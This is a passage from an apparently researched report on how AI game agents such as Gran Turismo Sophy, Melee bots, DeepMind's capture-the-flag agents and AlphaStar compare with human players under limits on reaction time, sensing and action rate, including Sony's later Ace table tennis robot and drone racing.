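The built-in AI drove with too little variety to prepare an agent for other opponents. Agents trained only against it drove too aggressively and often hit Sophy, probably because they misjudged what Sophy would do.

Agents that trained against accident-prone cars had the opposite problem. They learned that being near another car usually ended in a collision, so they kept away and stopped being competitive. Sony AI compared this to "learned helplessness".

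Both failures fit the earlier rule that a pass is worth trying when g > p × c, where p is the risk of a collision. Rough opponents raise p, so the agent gives up passes that would be safe against a careful driver. Predictable opponents lower p, so the agent takes risks that fail against other drivers. Timid driving could therefore come from a penalty that is too high or from opponents that are too rough, and lowering the penalty would be the wrong fix if the opponents are too rough.

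The comparison slightly favours the mixed group. The October Sophy had trained with the same mixture of opponents, so the mixed group faced a familiar style of driving in the test. Each group also had only five agents, though each agent took more than a week to train. Sony AI took the result seriously enough to keep choosing Sophy's training opponents by hand.

### Two races against people

The July and October events used the same cars, tracks and human drivers. Four Sophy cars raced four people on three tracks, with double points at Sarthe. The finishing positions give these scores.

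| Race | July: Sophy–humans | October: Sophy–humans |
|---|---|---|
| Seaside and Maggiore together | 40–38 | 54–24 |
| Sarthe, double points | 30–48 | 50–28 |
| Total | 70–86 | 104–52 |

Sophy won the first two races in July and held a narrow lead until the race at Sarthe, where the humans finished first, second, fifth and seventh. In October it took the top two places in every race.

Stewards did not find Sophy cleaner than the people it raced. In July, its cars received two collision penalties and a warning, while the humans received one penalty. In October, at Sarthe alone, Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact and the humans one, plus two warnings. Both teams also received smaller penalties there for leaving the track. These numbers are too small to establish which team drove more cleanly, but they are no evidence that Sophy won the rematch by driving more cleanly than it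 had in July.

At least one of Sophy's penalties was avoidable. In their replies to Nature's referees, the researchers said Sophy was penalised when it tried to pass in Sarthe's final chicane, although it had the skill to pass later in the race. They had already switched off the passing bonus in that chicane to discourage such attempts.

Part of the October margin came from Sophy's speed in qualifying, which earned it the odd starting positions and left the humans the even ones. If every car had finished where it started, Sophy would have scored 10 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 22 points in each race and the humans 17. With Sarthe counting double, the final score would have been 88–68. Sophy's driving during the races added 16 points to its total.

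This speed also made it easier for Sophy to drive cleanly. In the July time trials, Sophy faced one top driver on each track and was faster by 1.5 seconds a lap at Seaside, 0.2 at Maggiore and 1.8 at Sarthe. One of Nature's referees, J. Christian Gerdes, pointed out that a car with such an advantage does not need much skill at passing, because it stays in front once it gets there. It can also abandon a doubtful pass and try again on the next straight. A driver who is no faster than the car ahead might lose the race by being that cautious. Gerdes suggested racing people against earlier versions of Sophy with human lap times, which would have tested this, but the researchers replied that it was very difficult to arrange many tests with top drivers.

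A friendly rematch straight after the October event was a small test of how much clean driving hurt Sophy's results. In the official race at Sarthe, Sophy had switched from its special starting policy to a slightly more competitive one. In the rematch it kept the starting policy for the whole race, and the results were similar. This was only one race, but Sophy's lead evidently did not come from the more competitive policy.

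### What else changed between July and October

Michael Spranger, Sony AI's chief operating officer, told Digital Trends' *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer* that Sophy had at first been too aggressive, then lost in July because it was not aggressive enough. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces the defeat to other faults, which the team had 111 days to correct, so the penalties were not necessarily too high in July and about right in October.

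| Problem in July | Cause | Change before October |
|---|---|---|
| A Sophy car spun off at Sarthe | It switched in mid-corner from its network for driving alone to its network for traffic, which expected a slower line | One network for both |
| Sophy could not catch the leaders | It had rarely practised with a car 30 to 75 metres ahead, and relied too much on an input that showed only that some car was there | New practice scenarios, and removal of that input |
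| Sophy braked and let Tomoaki Yamanaka pass | Its training opponents were too slow to pass it back | Faster, well-behaved opponents |

The second problem was that Sophy drove more slowly when another car was ahead, which could easily be mistaken for excessive politeness. It had qualified at Sarthe nearly 1.5 seconds a lap faster than the humans, yet it stayed about a second behind the second-placed car until the last lap. The team suspected that other cars were slowing it down, because the fastest lap of the night came from the Sophy car that had spun off and was driving alone. Tests confirmed that Sophy slowed down even with an opponent about 60 metres ahead. A collision was not a risk at that distance, so lowering the collision penalty was not the obvious fix.

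The team also used a deeper network, with four layers of 2,048 units instead of two layers of 3,072. It changed the training algorithm to count seven steps of actual reward, rather than five, before relying on the network's prediction of later reward. New tests helped the team reject versions that slowed down without cause or braked when another car tried to pass.

Wurman and colleagues also made small changes to the rewards, so comparing the two events cannot isolate the effect of the penalties. A single race day also cannot prove that one version is better than another, as the researchers told Nature's referees. The October versions consistently beat the July ones in the researchers' own tests, which is stronger evidence.

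### How quickly Sophy acted

Sophy acted 10 times a second. The researchers tested rates from 5 to 60 and found no substantial gain above 10. A car responds too slowly for rapid steering changes to help much, so a tight limit on actions would have made little difference here, though it mattered a great deal in StarCraft.

Sophy needed 23 to 30 milliseconds to communicate with the game and compute an action, and up to 100 milliseconds could pass between an event and its next decision, so its reaction delay averaged about 75 to 80 milliseconds. That is close to that of the first version of OpenAI Five and much shorter than the 200 to 250 milliseconds that Wurman and colleagues quote for professional athletes.

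After a peer reviewer asked about Sophy's reaction time, the team retrained it with added delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds. All three agents still set superhuman lap times at Maggiore. Sophy therefore did not need fast reactions to be quick on an empty track, where the course is the same every lap.

The experiment did not cover racing in traffic, where a driver has to respond to other people's mistakes. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed, the one in front starts braking at 20 m/s², and the one behind brakes equally hard after t seconds. The second car is then closing at

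20 × t metres per second,

which is 1.6 m/s after a delay of 80 milliseconds and 5 m/s after 250. If the cars touch, Sophy's rear-end penalty, which depends on the square of this difference, is about ten times as large with the longer delay. Some of Sophy's good conduct may therefore have come from reacting faster than a person can. A version with human reactions would have to leave larger gaps or accept more collisions, and nobody has measured which it would do or how many places it would lose.

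The researchers argued to the referees that Sophy's coarser control offset its quick reactions, since human players' wheels and pedals send smooth signals 60 times a second. Their own test weakens this argument, because if acting more than ten times a second does not help Sophy, a limit of ten cannot be much of a handicap.

### What Sophy could and could not sense

Sophy received numerical data on nearby cars, the load on each tyre and how far each tyre was slipping, along with an exact map of the track edges. It could detect cars behind it as clearly as those in front, whereas people have to use mirrors or look around. Wurman and colleagues say that Sophy did not deliberately exploit human blind spots, because its training opponents had none.

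Human players also had some advantages. Sophy represented each opponent as a single point, with no length or direction. It could only learn about kerbs and surfaces beyond the track edge by driving on them. It could not change gear itself or adjust the traction control, which expert players often use at the start of a race.

Sony AI has since trained agents that drive from camera images. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, which beat the best human drivers with one car on the track at a time. Lee and colleagues then added opponents. Their agent receives measurements of its own car's motion and a forward view of only 64 by 64 pixels, with the mirror and on-screen display removed. A memory in the network helps it keep track of cars that have left the picture. During training,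 a second network that evaluates the agent's actions has access to exact positions, but the agent drives without them.

The researchers tested Sophy over four laps on three tracks, starting last behind 19 cars controlled by the built-in AI. They measured how far ahead of the next car it finished and how long it spent touching other cars. For comparison, former world champion Mikail Hizal drove three races on each track, and the team trained a version of Sophy against the built-in AI.

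The camera agent did best on the Tokyo track, where the walls leave little room for error. Lee and colleagues think it judged gaps better than Sophy because it could see which way other cars were pointing. At Spa it matched Sophy and beat Hizal.

At Sarthe the camera agent beat most of Hizal's results but spent more time in contact with other cars than he did. The team had tried to prevent this by considering only saved versions that had less contact than Hizal had in his worst race. But cars can spread out differently from one start to the next, and most collisions happened at the first corner. The version of Sophy that received exact positions had less contact there, so poorer information about other cars probably made clean driving harder.

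These tests show less about how the agent would treat people, because it trained and raced only against the built-in AI. In Sony AI's earlier experiment, training this way produced agents that were too aggressive towards other opponents. Lee and colleagues leave races against top human drivers to future work.

### Sophy for ordinary players

Players of Gran Turismo 7 first raced Sophy in February 2023, in a temporary mode with four tracks. Polyphony Digital wanted Sophy to set an example of good driving, so Sony AI encouraged it to stay between the lines. In the 2021 races, it had sometimes put two wheels on the grass. This was legal, but project lead Peter Wurman told Digital Trends it was "not exactly what you could do in a real race car".

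Sophy 2.0 became a permanent part of the game in November 2023, with 340 cars and nine tracks. It was deliberately not superhuman, according to the Sony AI researcher Kaushik Subramanian in GTPlanet's *How Sophy 2.0 is Different, and What Comes Next* (2023). Sony AI gave up speed to offer close, fair racing to many more players. Sophy 2.0 sometimes lost control or turned too late, and the team had experimented with ignoring its control inputs at random so that it had to recover.

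Version 2.1 followed in March 2025 and let players set up their own races on any of 19 tracks. Sophy 3.0 arrived that December in a paid add-on for the PlayStation 5. PlayStation Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 Power Pack DLC coming December 4* (2025) advertised the add-on with "intense, tail-to-nose battles". By July 2026, Sophy could drive well over 500 cars and race on dirt and snow.

People still had to decide what counted as acceptable driving. Subramanian said Polyphony Digital's experts would watch a new version and object to something it did. The researchers worked out which part of the reward had probably caused the behaviour, removed or changed that part, and retrained the agent. He said aggressiveness had been especially hard to get right. For version 2.1, Sony AI again worked with Polyphony Digital to balance Sophy's behaviour.

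Sony AI is looking for ways to reduce this work. Its researchers have used language models to write rewards and helped develop Residual-MPPI, which adjusts a trained agent's driving by adding a planning step, without retraining the network. Sony AI reports that this method needs as few as 100 laps of data to make Sophy drive more conservatively, compared with 80,000 for an alternative that uses further reinforcement learning. In July 2026 the company still presented both approaches as research, so the clean driving of the Sophy that people race at home probably still depends on hand-tuned rewards and the judgement of Polyphony Digital's drivers.

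## What happens when agents for other games are slowed to human speed?

Slowing an agent to human reaction times hurts its performance much more in some games than in others. In a fighting game, agents with human-like delays lost to a top player, while delayed agents in a team shooting game still won most of their matches against people. Sophy kept its superhuman lap times with an added delay of 250 milliseconds, but it was alone on the track, whereas an opponent may change the situation before a delayed action takes effect.

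### A fighting agent that reacted in 33 milliseconds

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a 2001 Nintendo game in which players try to knock each other off a platform. It runs at 60 frames a second and pushes its best players to the limits of their reaction time. Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent by self-play and took it to two major tournaments. The agent read the characters' positions, speeds and moves from the game's memory and reacted within two frames, or 33 milliseconds. They report that it played ten professionals ranked between 16th and 70th and scored more knockouts than each of its opponents, with a total of 65 to 36.

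Critics objected to the agent's reaction speed, since people need more than 200 milliseconds to react. The researchers replied that its character, Captain Falcon, was poorly suited to exploiting fast reactions, because many of his attacks take about 250 milliseconds to become active. This only partly answers the objection, because the agent could still dodge or block almost at once.

Firoiu and colleagues also trained agents with a delay, giving each one the most recent frames and its own recent actions as input. Agents with a delay of two or four frames still played fairly well. Performance dropped sharply at around six to ten frames, which is only 100 to 167 milliseconds.

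In a follow-up study, *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) imposed longer delays by putting a queue between the agent and the game, so that each action took effect a fixed number of steps after the agent chose it. This interface limit applied during both training and play. They first tested it on six Atari games, with delays of up to 333 milliseconds. Scores fell clearly in five, and the results for Ms. Pac-Man were mixed. In Melee, agents with delays of up to 250 milliseconds learned more slowly against the built-in opponent and ended with lower rewards.

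### Why delay is hard to learn with

A delayed agent has to choose an action for a situation it has not yet seen. Suppose a Melee agent with a 200-millisecond delay sees its opponent within reach and decides to attack. The attack starts 12 frames later. By then the opponent may have moved away, and the agent's own character may be mid-jump because of an earlier action still in the queue.

Small errors in predicting the future can have large effects. Each Melee character has more than 300 animation states, such as running, crouching or being stunned, and the same button can do different things in different states. A slight error in position can also turn a hit into a miss.

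The current state of the game is therefore not enough to choose a good action. The agent also needs to know which actions are waiting in the queue. If it has A possible actions and a delay of d steps, each state of the game can occur with

A^d

different queues. The 2017 agent had 54 actions, and the later agents used the same interface. With a delay of six steps, that gives 54⁶, or about 25 billion possible queues for every state. No agent can try them all, so it has to learn how queued actions change the game.

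Delay also makes it harder to tell which actions earned a reward. The 2017 team suspected this was the main reason its delayed agents did badly. In the follow-up, the researchers adjusted the training so each action got credit only for rewards that arrived after it took effect.

People also react with a delay, and experiments in psychology suggest that the brain compensates by predicting. In one optical illusion, people see a moving object slightly ahead of its true position. Firoiu and colleagues argue that this kind of anticipation lets people return a tennis serve despite their slow reactions.

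They gave their agents a similar ability. A second neural network, P, took the current state and the oldest action in the queue, and predicted the state one step later. It then repeated this for the next action:

ŝ(0) = s(t)

ŝ(i + 1) = P(ŝ(i), a(t − d + i)).

Here s(t) is the state the agent sees at step t, a is the action it chose at the step in brackets, and ŝ(i) is the predicted state i steps ahead. After d repetitions, the agent has estimated the state in which its new action will take effect, and it chooses the action for that state. The true state arrived a few steps later, so the network could learn from its prediction errors.

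### Against a ranked professional

The researchers tested their agents against "Professor Pro", the top player in the UK and 41st in the world. The agents acted on every second frame, which added an average of half a frame to the delay. An agent with a delay of d steps therefore had an average reaction time of

2d + 0.5 frames,

or about 208 milliseconds for six steps and 242 for seven. Both are below the usual human figure of 250 milliseconds, but the researchers considered 200 the lowest plausible one.

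| Agent | Average reaction time | Training | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without prediction | 208 ms | 7 days | 0 of 6 |
| With prediction | 208 ms | 3 days | 3 of 8 |
| With prediction | 242 ms | 10 days | 2 of 7 |

These are too few games to prove that prediction helped. If the two agents with a 208-millisecond delay had been equally good, the chance that all three wins in their 14 games would go to the predictive one is

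C(8, 3) / C(14, 3) = 56 / 364 ≈ 15%.

Games between agents are better evidence. When the researchers trained agents with a four-step delay against one another, the agent that predicted all four steps beat the others by a wide margin, including one that predicted only two.

Agents that used prediction did slightly worse than those without it against Melee's built-in opponent. That opponent is mostly deterministic and easy to exploit, so an agent gains little from a better model of the game, and the extra network slows its training. Testing only against a weak scripted opponent would not have shown the benefit of prediction, which is also a reason for caution about the AlphaStar tests that used the Elite bot.

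No agent without a delay played Professor Pro, so the experiment does not show exactly how much the delay weakened the later agents. Still, the 2017 agent outscored all ten ranked players in its results with a reaction time of 33 milliseconds, while the later agents lost to a ranked player with reaction times of more than 200 milliseconds. Reaction speed was probably a large part of the 2017 agent's advantage, although the later agents were also trained differently.

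Slowing the agent to human speed increased the computing it needed, because each extra step of delay required another run of the prediction network. At nine steps, or about 308 milliseconds, the agent could no longer keep up with the game, so it could not play people. The network also treated the opponent as part of the environment rather than as a player with plans. It may therefore have been least reliable when a skilled player did something unexpected.

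### Capture the flag

DeepMind's agents for Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter, coped much better with delay. They played a version of capture the flag in which two teams try to take each other's flag within five minutes. Players can tag opponents to send them back to base. The agents saw the game from their character's point of view, as a person does, but at only 84 by 84 pixels and 15 times a second.

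The first agents had no added delay. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) compared these agents with 40 experienced players in the same game, so they did not need a human baseline from laboratory tests.

| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time from an opponent appearing to an attempted tag | 258 ms | 559 ms |
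| Time from an opponent appearing to a successful tag | 233 ms | 627 ms |
| Share of tag attempts that succeeded | 80% | 48% |
| Share of tags made at long range | 0.5% | 17% |

The people took more than twice the usual 250 milliseconds to react, so an agent with a 250-millisecond delay may still be faster than a person in a real game. People had an advantage at long range, helped by their sharper picture and finer aim.

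Jaderberg and colleagues then handicapped the trained agents by discarding some of their tags at random. When this cut the agents' accuracy from 80% to 40%, their win rate against a team of mid-level scripted bots fell from 100% to 90%. At human accuracy, the agents were still more likely to win than people were. Raising the average time to a successful tag to 375 milliseconds didn't change the agents' win rate, but raising it to 448 milliseconds reduced the rate to 85%.

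The accuracy test is more informative than the speed test. The agents' results began to worsen at 448 milliseconds, when they were still well ahead of the 627 that people needed. Both tests may have exaggerated how much the handicap hurt the agents' results, because DeepMind did not retrain them. An agent trained with poor aim might learn to get closer or avoid some fights.

DeepMind later trained agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, or four agent steps. In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) report that strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents and intermediate players won 12%. Two professional games testers had won 25% of their games against the agents without a delay and drawn another 6%. Testers who looked for weaknesses in the delayed agents won 30%. If the conditions were otherwise the same, the delay raised the testers'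 win rate by only about five percentage points.

The delay probably removed most of the agents' advantage in reaction time. If it added to the 258 milliseconds measured earlier, the total would be 525 milliseconds, close to the human 559. The delayed agents also tagged opponents about as often as people did. They still captured, picked up and recovered flags more often than people did, so their advantage no longer came mainly from winning duels.

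The testers gained far more from studying the agents than from the delay. In an earlier test, they played the undelayed agents repeatedly on one complex map. After six hours they could win consistently, by drawing the agents' preferred routes and coordinating to avoid them. They could not do this in the games behind their 25% win rate, because the map changed every game.

Delay may have hurt the Quake agents less than the Melee agents because much of a capture-the-flag match is spent navigating the map and deciding when to attack or defend. A quarter of a second matters little for those decisions, but it can decide almost every exchange in Melee. The training also differed. The undelayed Quake agents trained for about 450,000 games, and DeepMind probably gave the delayed ones a similar amount, while the best Melee agent trained for three days. More training might have made the Melee agents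 less sensitive to delay.

Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledged that they had not put people and agents on equal terms. They expected doing so to remain very difficult in any action video game.

### Drone races and outside cameras

In physical contests, hardware limits people and machines alike. A drone's motors produce the same thrust whoever is flying it. The difference is mostly in sensing, because a computer can use sensors that a human pilot does not have.

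In June 2022, researchers raced an autonomous drone against three champion pilots in a flight arena in Zurich. The pilots had a week to practise on the track and could fly either their own drones, which had similar capabilities, or drones identical to the autonomous one. The autonomous drone beat all three in time trials, according to *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023).

The researchers acknowledged that their drone had two advantages. A motion capture system, which tracks objects with cameras around the arena, measured the drone's position and movement almost perfectly. The drone also reacted faster than the pilots. Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021) found in *Human-Piloted Drone Racing* that 21 experienced pilots, flying in a simulator, steered an average of 220 milliseconds after moving their eyes.

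The drone took a shorter path than the pilots and flew closer to the edges of the gates. Exact position data probably made this safer, since a pilot who is unsure of the distance to a gate has to leave more room.

*On Your Own* (2025) describes a later race in which a human pilot beat an autonomous drone that used no external sensors on the track. The drone's best lap took 5.60 seconds, compared with 5.04 for the pilot, and its top speed was 21.15 metres per second, compared with 25.63. The two races used different tracks and systems, so we can't attribute the change of winner to sensing alone. Isolating the effect of sensing would require flying the same drone on the same track with and without motion capture.

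### Table tennis under official rules

Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, plays under the sport's normal rules but senses the ball in ways no person can. Earlier robots usually played simplified versions of the game, with modified rackets or special serving rules. Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues (2026), in *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, describe matches with regulation balls, a full-sized court and licensed umpires. The only rule change was that the first player to reach 11 points won the game, even by a single point, as in Japan's professional league.

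Those rules cover equipment and serving but did not stop Sony AI from placing nine cameras around the court. The cameras located the ball 200 times a second, to within about three millimetres. Three more camera systems measured the ball's spin by tracking its printed logo. Fortune (2026) listed the nine "camera eyes" among the robot's "non-human attributes".

Sony AI puts Ace's total delay at 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. In fast rallies, shots are often less than 500 milliseconds apart. With a 500-millisecond gap, Ace has about 480 left to move and hit the ball, while a person who waits to see the shot has about 270. In one rally, the ball clipped the net and Ace began to change its movement 49 milliseconds later, well before a person could have responded.

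People can make up some of this time by watching an opponent's body and racket before the shot. Ace could not do this, because its network received data only on the ball and the robot itself.

Dürr and colleagues conclude that the robot, Ace, won points through consistency rather than by hitting harder. Its fastest shot travelled at 16.4 metres a second, while it returned human shots of up to 19.6. The human players' winning shots were faster than their average, but Ace's were similar to its other returns. Fast and precise sensing presumably helped, but Sony AI did not slow the robot's reactions in these matches to find out how much.

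In April 2025, Ace won three of its five matches against elite players, who had trained intensively for more than ten years. It lost both of its matches against professionals, winning one of the seven games.

Sony AI then made the robot faster. It fitted stronger motors, trained a larger network and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5. Between February and April 2026, Ace played eight professionals and won at least one match against seven of them, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). They included Miu Hirano, once ranked fifth in the world.

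Five of the nine sessions were internal tests without outside umpires. The results were more mixed in the other four, where Ace won every match against Hirano and Miyuu Kihara, half of those against one male professional and a third of those against another. Except for one player who had two sessions, the players were also facing Ace for the first time, so they had little chance to learn its weaknesses.

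Hirano described another advantage of Ace's that a reaction delay would not remove. Against a person, she could guess when her opponent was discouraged or under pressure and adjust her play. She saw no such signs from Ace, which she said made it incredibly difficult to play against.

### The Grok challenge

Elon Musk has proposed a League of Legends match between Grok 5 and T1 that would limit what the model sees and how fast it acts. In a post on 25 November 2025, quoted by GameRevolution, he specified that the camera should show the model no more than a person with 20/20 vision would see, and that its "reaction latency and click rate" should be "no faster than human".

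The camera condition is strict compared with earlier matches because Grok would have to recognise everything from the picture, which AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did not have to do. It would also have to learn the game by reading about it and experimenting, according to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025).

The speed condition is much vaguer because it does not specify which human. Sheep Esports took it to mean average human ability, but a professional player can react and click faster than the average person. Musk also did not say whether the click limit would apply to short bursts or only to an average, which was the main weakness of AlphaStar's first caps. Neither condition limits how accurately the model can aim.

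For a large model, computing time could be a more serious limit than the rules. To match a reaction time of 250 milliseconds, Grok would have to process the camera image, choose an action and carry it out within that time. Even the Melee agents, which were far smaller, failed to keep up with their game once they had to predict nine steps ahead.

Marc Merrill, co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, replied to Musk that he was open to discussing the match. Sheep Esports reported that most people expected T1 to win under these conditions. Former professional player Yiliang "Doublelift" Peng promised to shave his head if he ever lost to Grok. No result appears to have been reported by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the match will still take place.

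## Did limited agents play with better strategy?

The later AlphaStar used a wider range of strategies than the agents that beat MaNa, but DeepMind had changed its training as well as its limits, so we can't attribute the difference to the limits alone. In its October announcement, DeepMind (2019) listed the camera and the tighter action limits alongside other changes. The new version could play all three races, and its league of training opponents was fully automated. That league started only from agents that had learned by imitating people, while the earlier one had included agents from past experiments.

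### Three uses of human games

AlphaStar's human prior had three parts. The first was its starting point, a network trained to predict what human players would do next.

The second was a penalty during reinforcement learning whenever the agent's action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network. The penalty used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In one common form it is

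D = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / h(a)),

where p(a) is the probability that the agent gives to action a, and h(a) is the probability that the imitation network gives to it.

Suppose people select units in some awkward way 0.1% of the time. An agent that does so 1% of the time has a divergence of about 0.014, while one that does so half the time has a divergence of 2.8, about 200 times as much. The penalty for trying an inhuman action occasionally is therefore small, but using it often must help the agent enough to outweigh a much larger penalty. This could explain how the prior discouraged AlphaStar, as DeepMind believes it did, from using the advantages its interface still allowed, such as selecting any set of units across the map.

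The third part was a reward for following a human plan. The system picked a human game at random and took from it the player's build order, meaning the first 20 units and buildings made, and a list of everything the player had built or researched by the end. The agent lost reward for departing from either. Vinyals and colleagues measured departures from the build order by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. If the human built worker, worker, pylon, worker and the agent built worker, pylon, worker, worker, the distance is 2.

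DeepMind switched on each of these rewards only a quarter of the time. The agent had no plan to follow in some training games or on Battle.net, where it chose its own strategy.

An ablation added the parts one by one. The last column uses the same approximation as the earlier table of action caps.

| Version | Test Elo | Chance of beating the version above |
|---|---|---|
| No human data | 149 | – |
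| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 | 58% |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 | 83% |
| The same, with rewards for following human plans | 1,540 | 64% |

The agent without human data rated below StarCraft II's "very easy" built-in opponent, which scored 418. More surprisingly, the third row shows that reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation without the penalty for departing from human play, compared with 464 with it. Vinyals and colleagues explain that human data kept the agent exploring a wide range of relevant strategies. Without the penalty, an agent can presumably settle on a few tricks that beat copies of itself and lose the rest of what it had learned from people.

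### The league and the limits

AlphaStar's league had a large effect too. Main exploiters, which trained only to beat the current main agents, raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693. League exploiters, which looked for weaknesses shared by every agent in the league, raised it to 1,824. For comparison, removing the action cap lowered the rating by 148 points.

DeepMind changed one factor at a time, so these figures do not show how the factors combine. The effects of the league and the prior are also hard to separate, because each main exploiter restarted from the imitation network after adding a copy of itself to the league. The main agents therefore kept facing opponents that had begun from human play.

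Elo is a poor measure of strategic range. An agent trained purely by self-play had an Elo of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 of the standard agent, which also trained against older opponents. But its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the standard agent, because it had lost the ability to beat some of its earlier versions. DeepMind published only Elo for the agents with different action caps, so those results cannot show whether a tighter cap made an agent's strategy any richer.

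### From Stalkers to mixed armies

The clearest change was in the armies. In December 2018, AlphaStar had beaten MaNa's Immortals with a mass of Stalkers that attacked from several sides at once. The later Protoss agent usually took a second base early and then raided its opponent's workers, first with Adepts (light ground troops) and then with Oracles (flying units). Liu (2021) adds in *Rethinking of AlphaStar* that this agent fought best once it had a large, mixed army.

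The limits probably helped end the mass-Stalker style. Controlling three groups of Stalkers in different places is much harder with a camera and a limit of 22 actions per five seconds. But an army made of one kind of unit is also an easy target for an exploiter, and the later agent had to prepare for Terran and Zerg opponents as well as Protoss. Either the limits or these other factors could have ended the style on their own.

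Opinions differed on how much of the later agent's success came from its decisions. TLO thought it was very good at judging its position and chose exactly the right times to fight or back off. Its decisions in other situations were less impressive. Irpan (2019), in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, reported a rough consensus that the agent had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game but won anyway through very good mechanics. He was relaying others' views and had not yet read the Nature paper.

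Liu reached a similar view after studying the games, and gave an example where control and strategy are hard to separate. Zerglings, which are small, fast attackers, ran into AlphaStar's base to kill its workers. Liu thinks a sensible person would have moved the workers away. AlphaStar made them fight, pulled each injured one out in time, and lost none. In a similar attack by more Zerglings, it lost two workers.

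AlphaStar was right to stand its ground only because it could control each worker so well. Liu argues that without that accuracy, AlphaStar would not have chosen some of its more aggressive tactics. A cap on the number of actions does little to reduce this advantage because it doesn't limit how accurate each action can be.

Liu also calculated that the Protoss agent made 58% more effective actions per minute than its opponents, excluding camera movements. That figure is probably too high. Liu took the game's count of effective actions (182 for the agent and 154 for the humans) and reduced each by the share of actions that moved the camera. But DeepMind says StarCraft II already excludes camera movements from APM. If it also excludes them from the effective count, the agent's lead was about 18%.

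### Ninety games on Battle.net

Liu watched the recordings of all 90 games that the final agents played on Battle.net and found that each agent had essentially one opening:

- **Protoss** built Adepts and then Oracles in every game, against all three races.
- **Terran** mostly made a Reaper, a fast scout and raider, then Hellions, which are light vehicles, and then Banshees.
- **Zerg** took an early second base and moved on to an attack with Ravagers, a kind of mobile artillery, in 93.3% of its games, or 28 of 30.

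Liu contrasts this with a 2019 tournament final in which the professional Classic used six different tactics in six games. Classic faced the same well-prepared opponent every time, whereas AlphaStar met strangers who did not know who they were playing. An agent loses little by repeating its best opening against such opponents, and many human players on the server do the same. It would be fairer to compare AlphaStar's openings with those of the people it played.

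The way DeepMind tested the agents may also have made them look narrower than they were. During training, the agents had learned to follow many human build orders on request. If DeepMind had given them a different plan for each Battle.net game, they could presumably have varied their openings, though they might have won fewer games.

The agents scouted unevenly. The Zerg agent never sent a worker to look at its opponent's base. It relied on Overlords, floating units that are much slower than workers, and lost some games to early attacks it might have seen coming. The Terran agent seldom scouted, except against other Terrans, when it checked around its own base for hidden buildings. The Protoss agent scouted most often. Liu considers the agents' scouting better than that of earlier scripted bots, and suggests that they may have learned that a worker was more valuable gathering resources than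 scouting.

How AlphaStar responded to the unexpected is stronger evidence of a strategic weakness, because repeating a plan that has stopped working does not help against anyone. Liu describes several such games:

- An opponent defended with Lurkers, which attack while invisible. AlphaStar advanced and retreated for minutes without building a detector, although it was able to.
- Early in another game, a Zerg player spread creep, a living carpet that other races cannot build on, over the site of AlphaStar's next base. AlphaStar kept trying to build there for about five minutes.
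- A third opponent, far behind, ignored AlphaStar's army and attacked its buildings. AlphaStar had an army and workforce of 135 supply (the game's measure of population) against 38, but its troops wandered the map while its buildings fell, and it lost.

AlphaStar also lost to a variation on the cannon rush, in which a player sneaks defensive cannons into the enemy base. It had learned to counter the usual version by sending workers to attack the first buildings. This opponent won by placing a cannon in a narrow gap between two other buildings, where the workers could not attack it together.

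DeepMind had tested its agents against this kind of attack. During training, Vinyals and colleagues measured the main agents against 17 hand-picked strategies, including a cannon rush, and the agents beat more and more of them. But those opponents were programs trained to carry out a given strategy, so such a test may miss a small change that a person improvises.

Liu selected these games to illustrate defects, so they do not show how often AlphaStar failed to adapt. It won 61 of the 90. However, the games suggest that limiting AlphaStar's speed had not made it able to solve problems it had never encountered.

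### What the human prior may have cost

Liu blames part of this on the human prior. Rewards for following human build orders push an agent to copy people rather than explore, and the penalty for unusual actions keeps it from departing far from human play even when that would help. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero became stronger without using any.

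The prior certainly affected how AlphaStar played. Players who studied the recordings noticed that it destroyed small obstacles outside its base. People do this to avoid clicking on one by mistake during a fight, but AlphaStar could not misclick. It had presumably copied the habit from human players, and the habit never made it lose a game.

The ablation is evidence against the idea that imitating humans simply makes an agent less inventive, because the agent trained without human data was far too weak to invent anything useful. But the agents in the ablation trained for only a few days. A much longer run without human data might have discovered strategies that the human prior prevented agents from finding, as happened in Go.

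Choi also points out that strategies an agent develops only against other agents may not be relevant when it meets humans. If a new attack works because every agent in the league defends badly against it, a person may still stop it at once.

OpenAI Five shows that an agent can learn a complex game through self-play, without examples from human games. OpenAI reported in June 2018 that it often gave up its safer side of the map to take over its opponent's. Professional teams had come to favour the same tactic only in the previous few years. OpenAI Five did have other help, including detailed rewards and hand-written scripts, and each of its networks controlled a single hero rather than a whole economy and army.

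Kelazhur, one of DeepMind's professional advisers, disagreed that AlphaStar was merely imitating. In DeepMind's announcement, he called its strategies and style entirely its own and wondered how much of the game professionals had really explored. He attributed this to the league in which AlphaStar trained, not to the limits on the agent. He and Liu could both be right, since an agent can have an unusual opening and use it every time.

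### The BlizzCon games

AlphaStar played the public again in November 2019 at BlizzCon, Blizzard's fan convention. Digital Trends mentions people trying to beat it there, and Choi's thesis includes the matches as an evaluation that was not part of the Nature paper.

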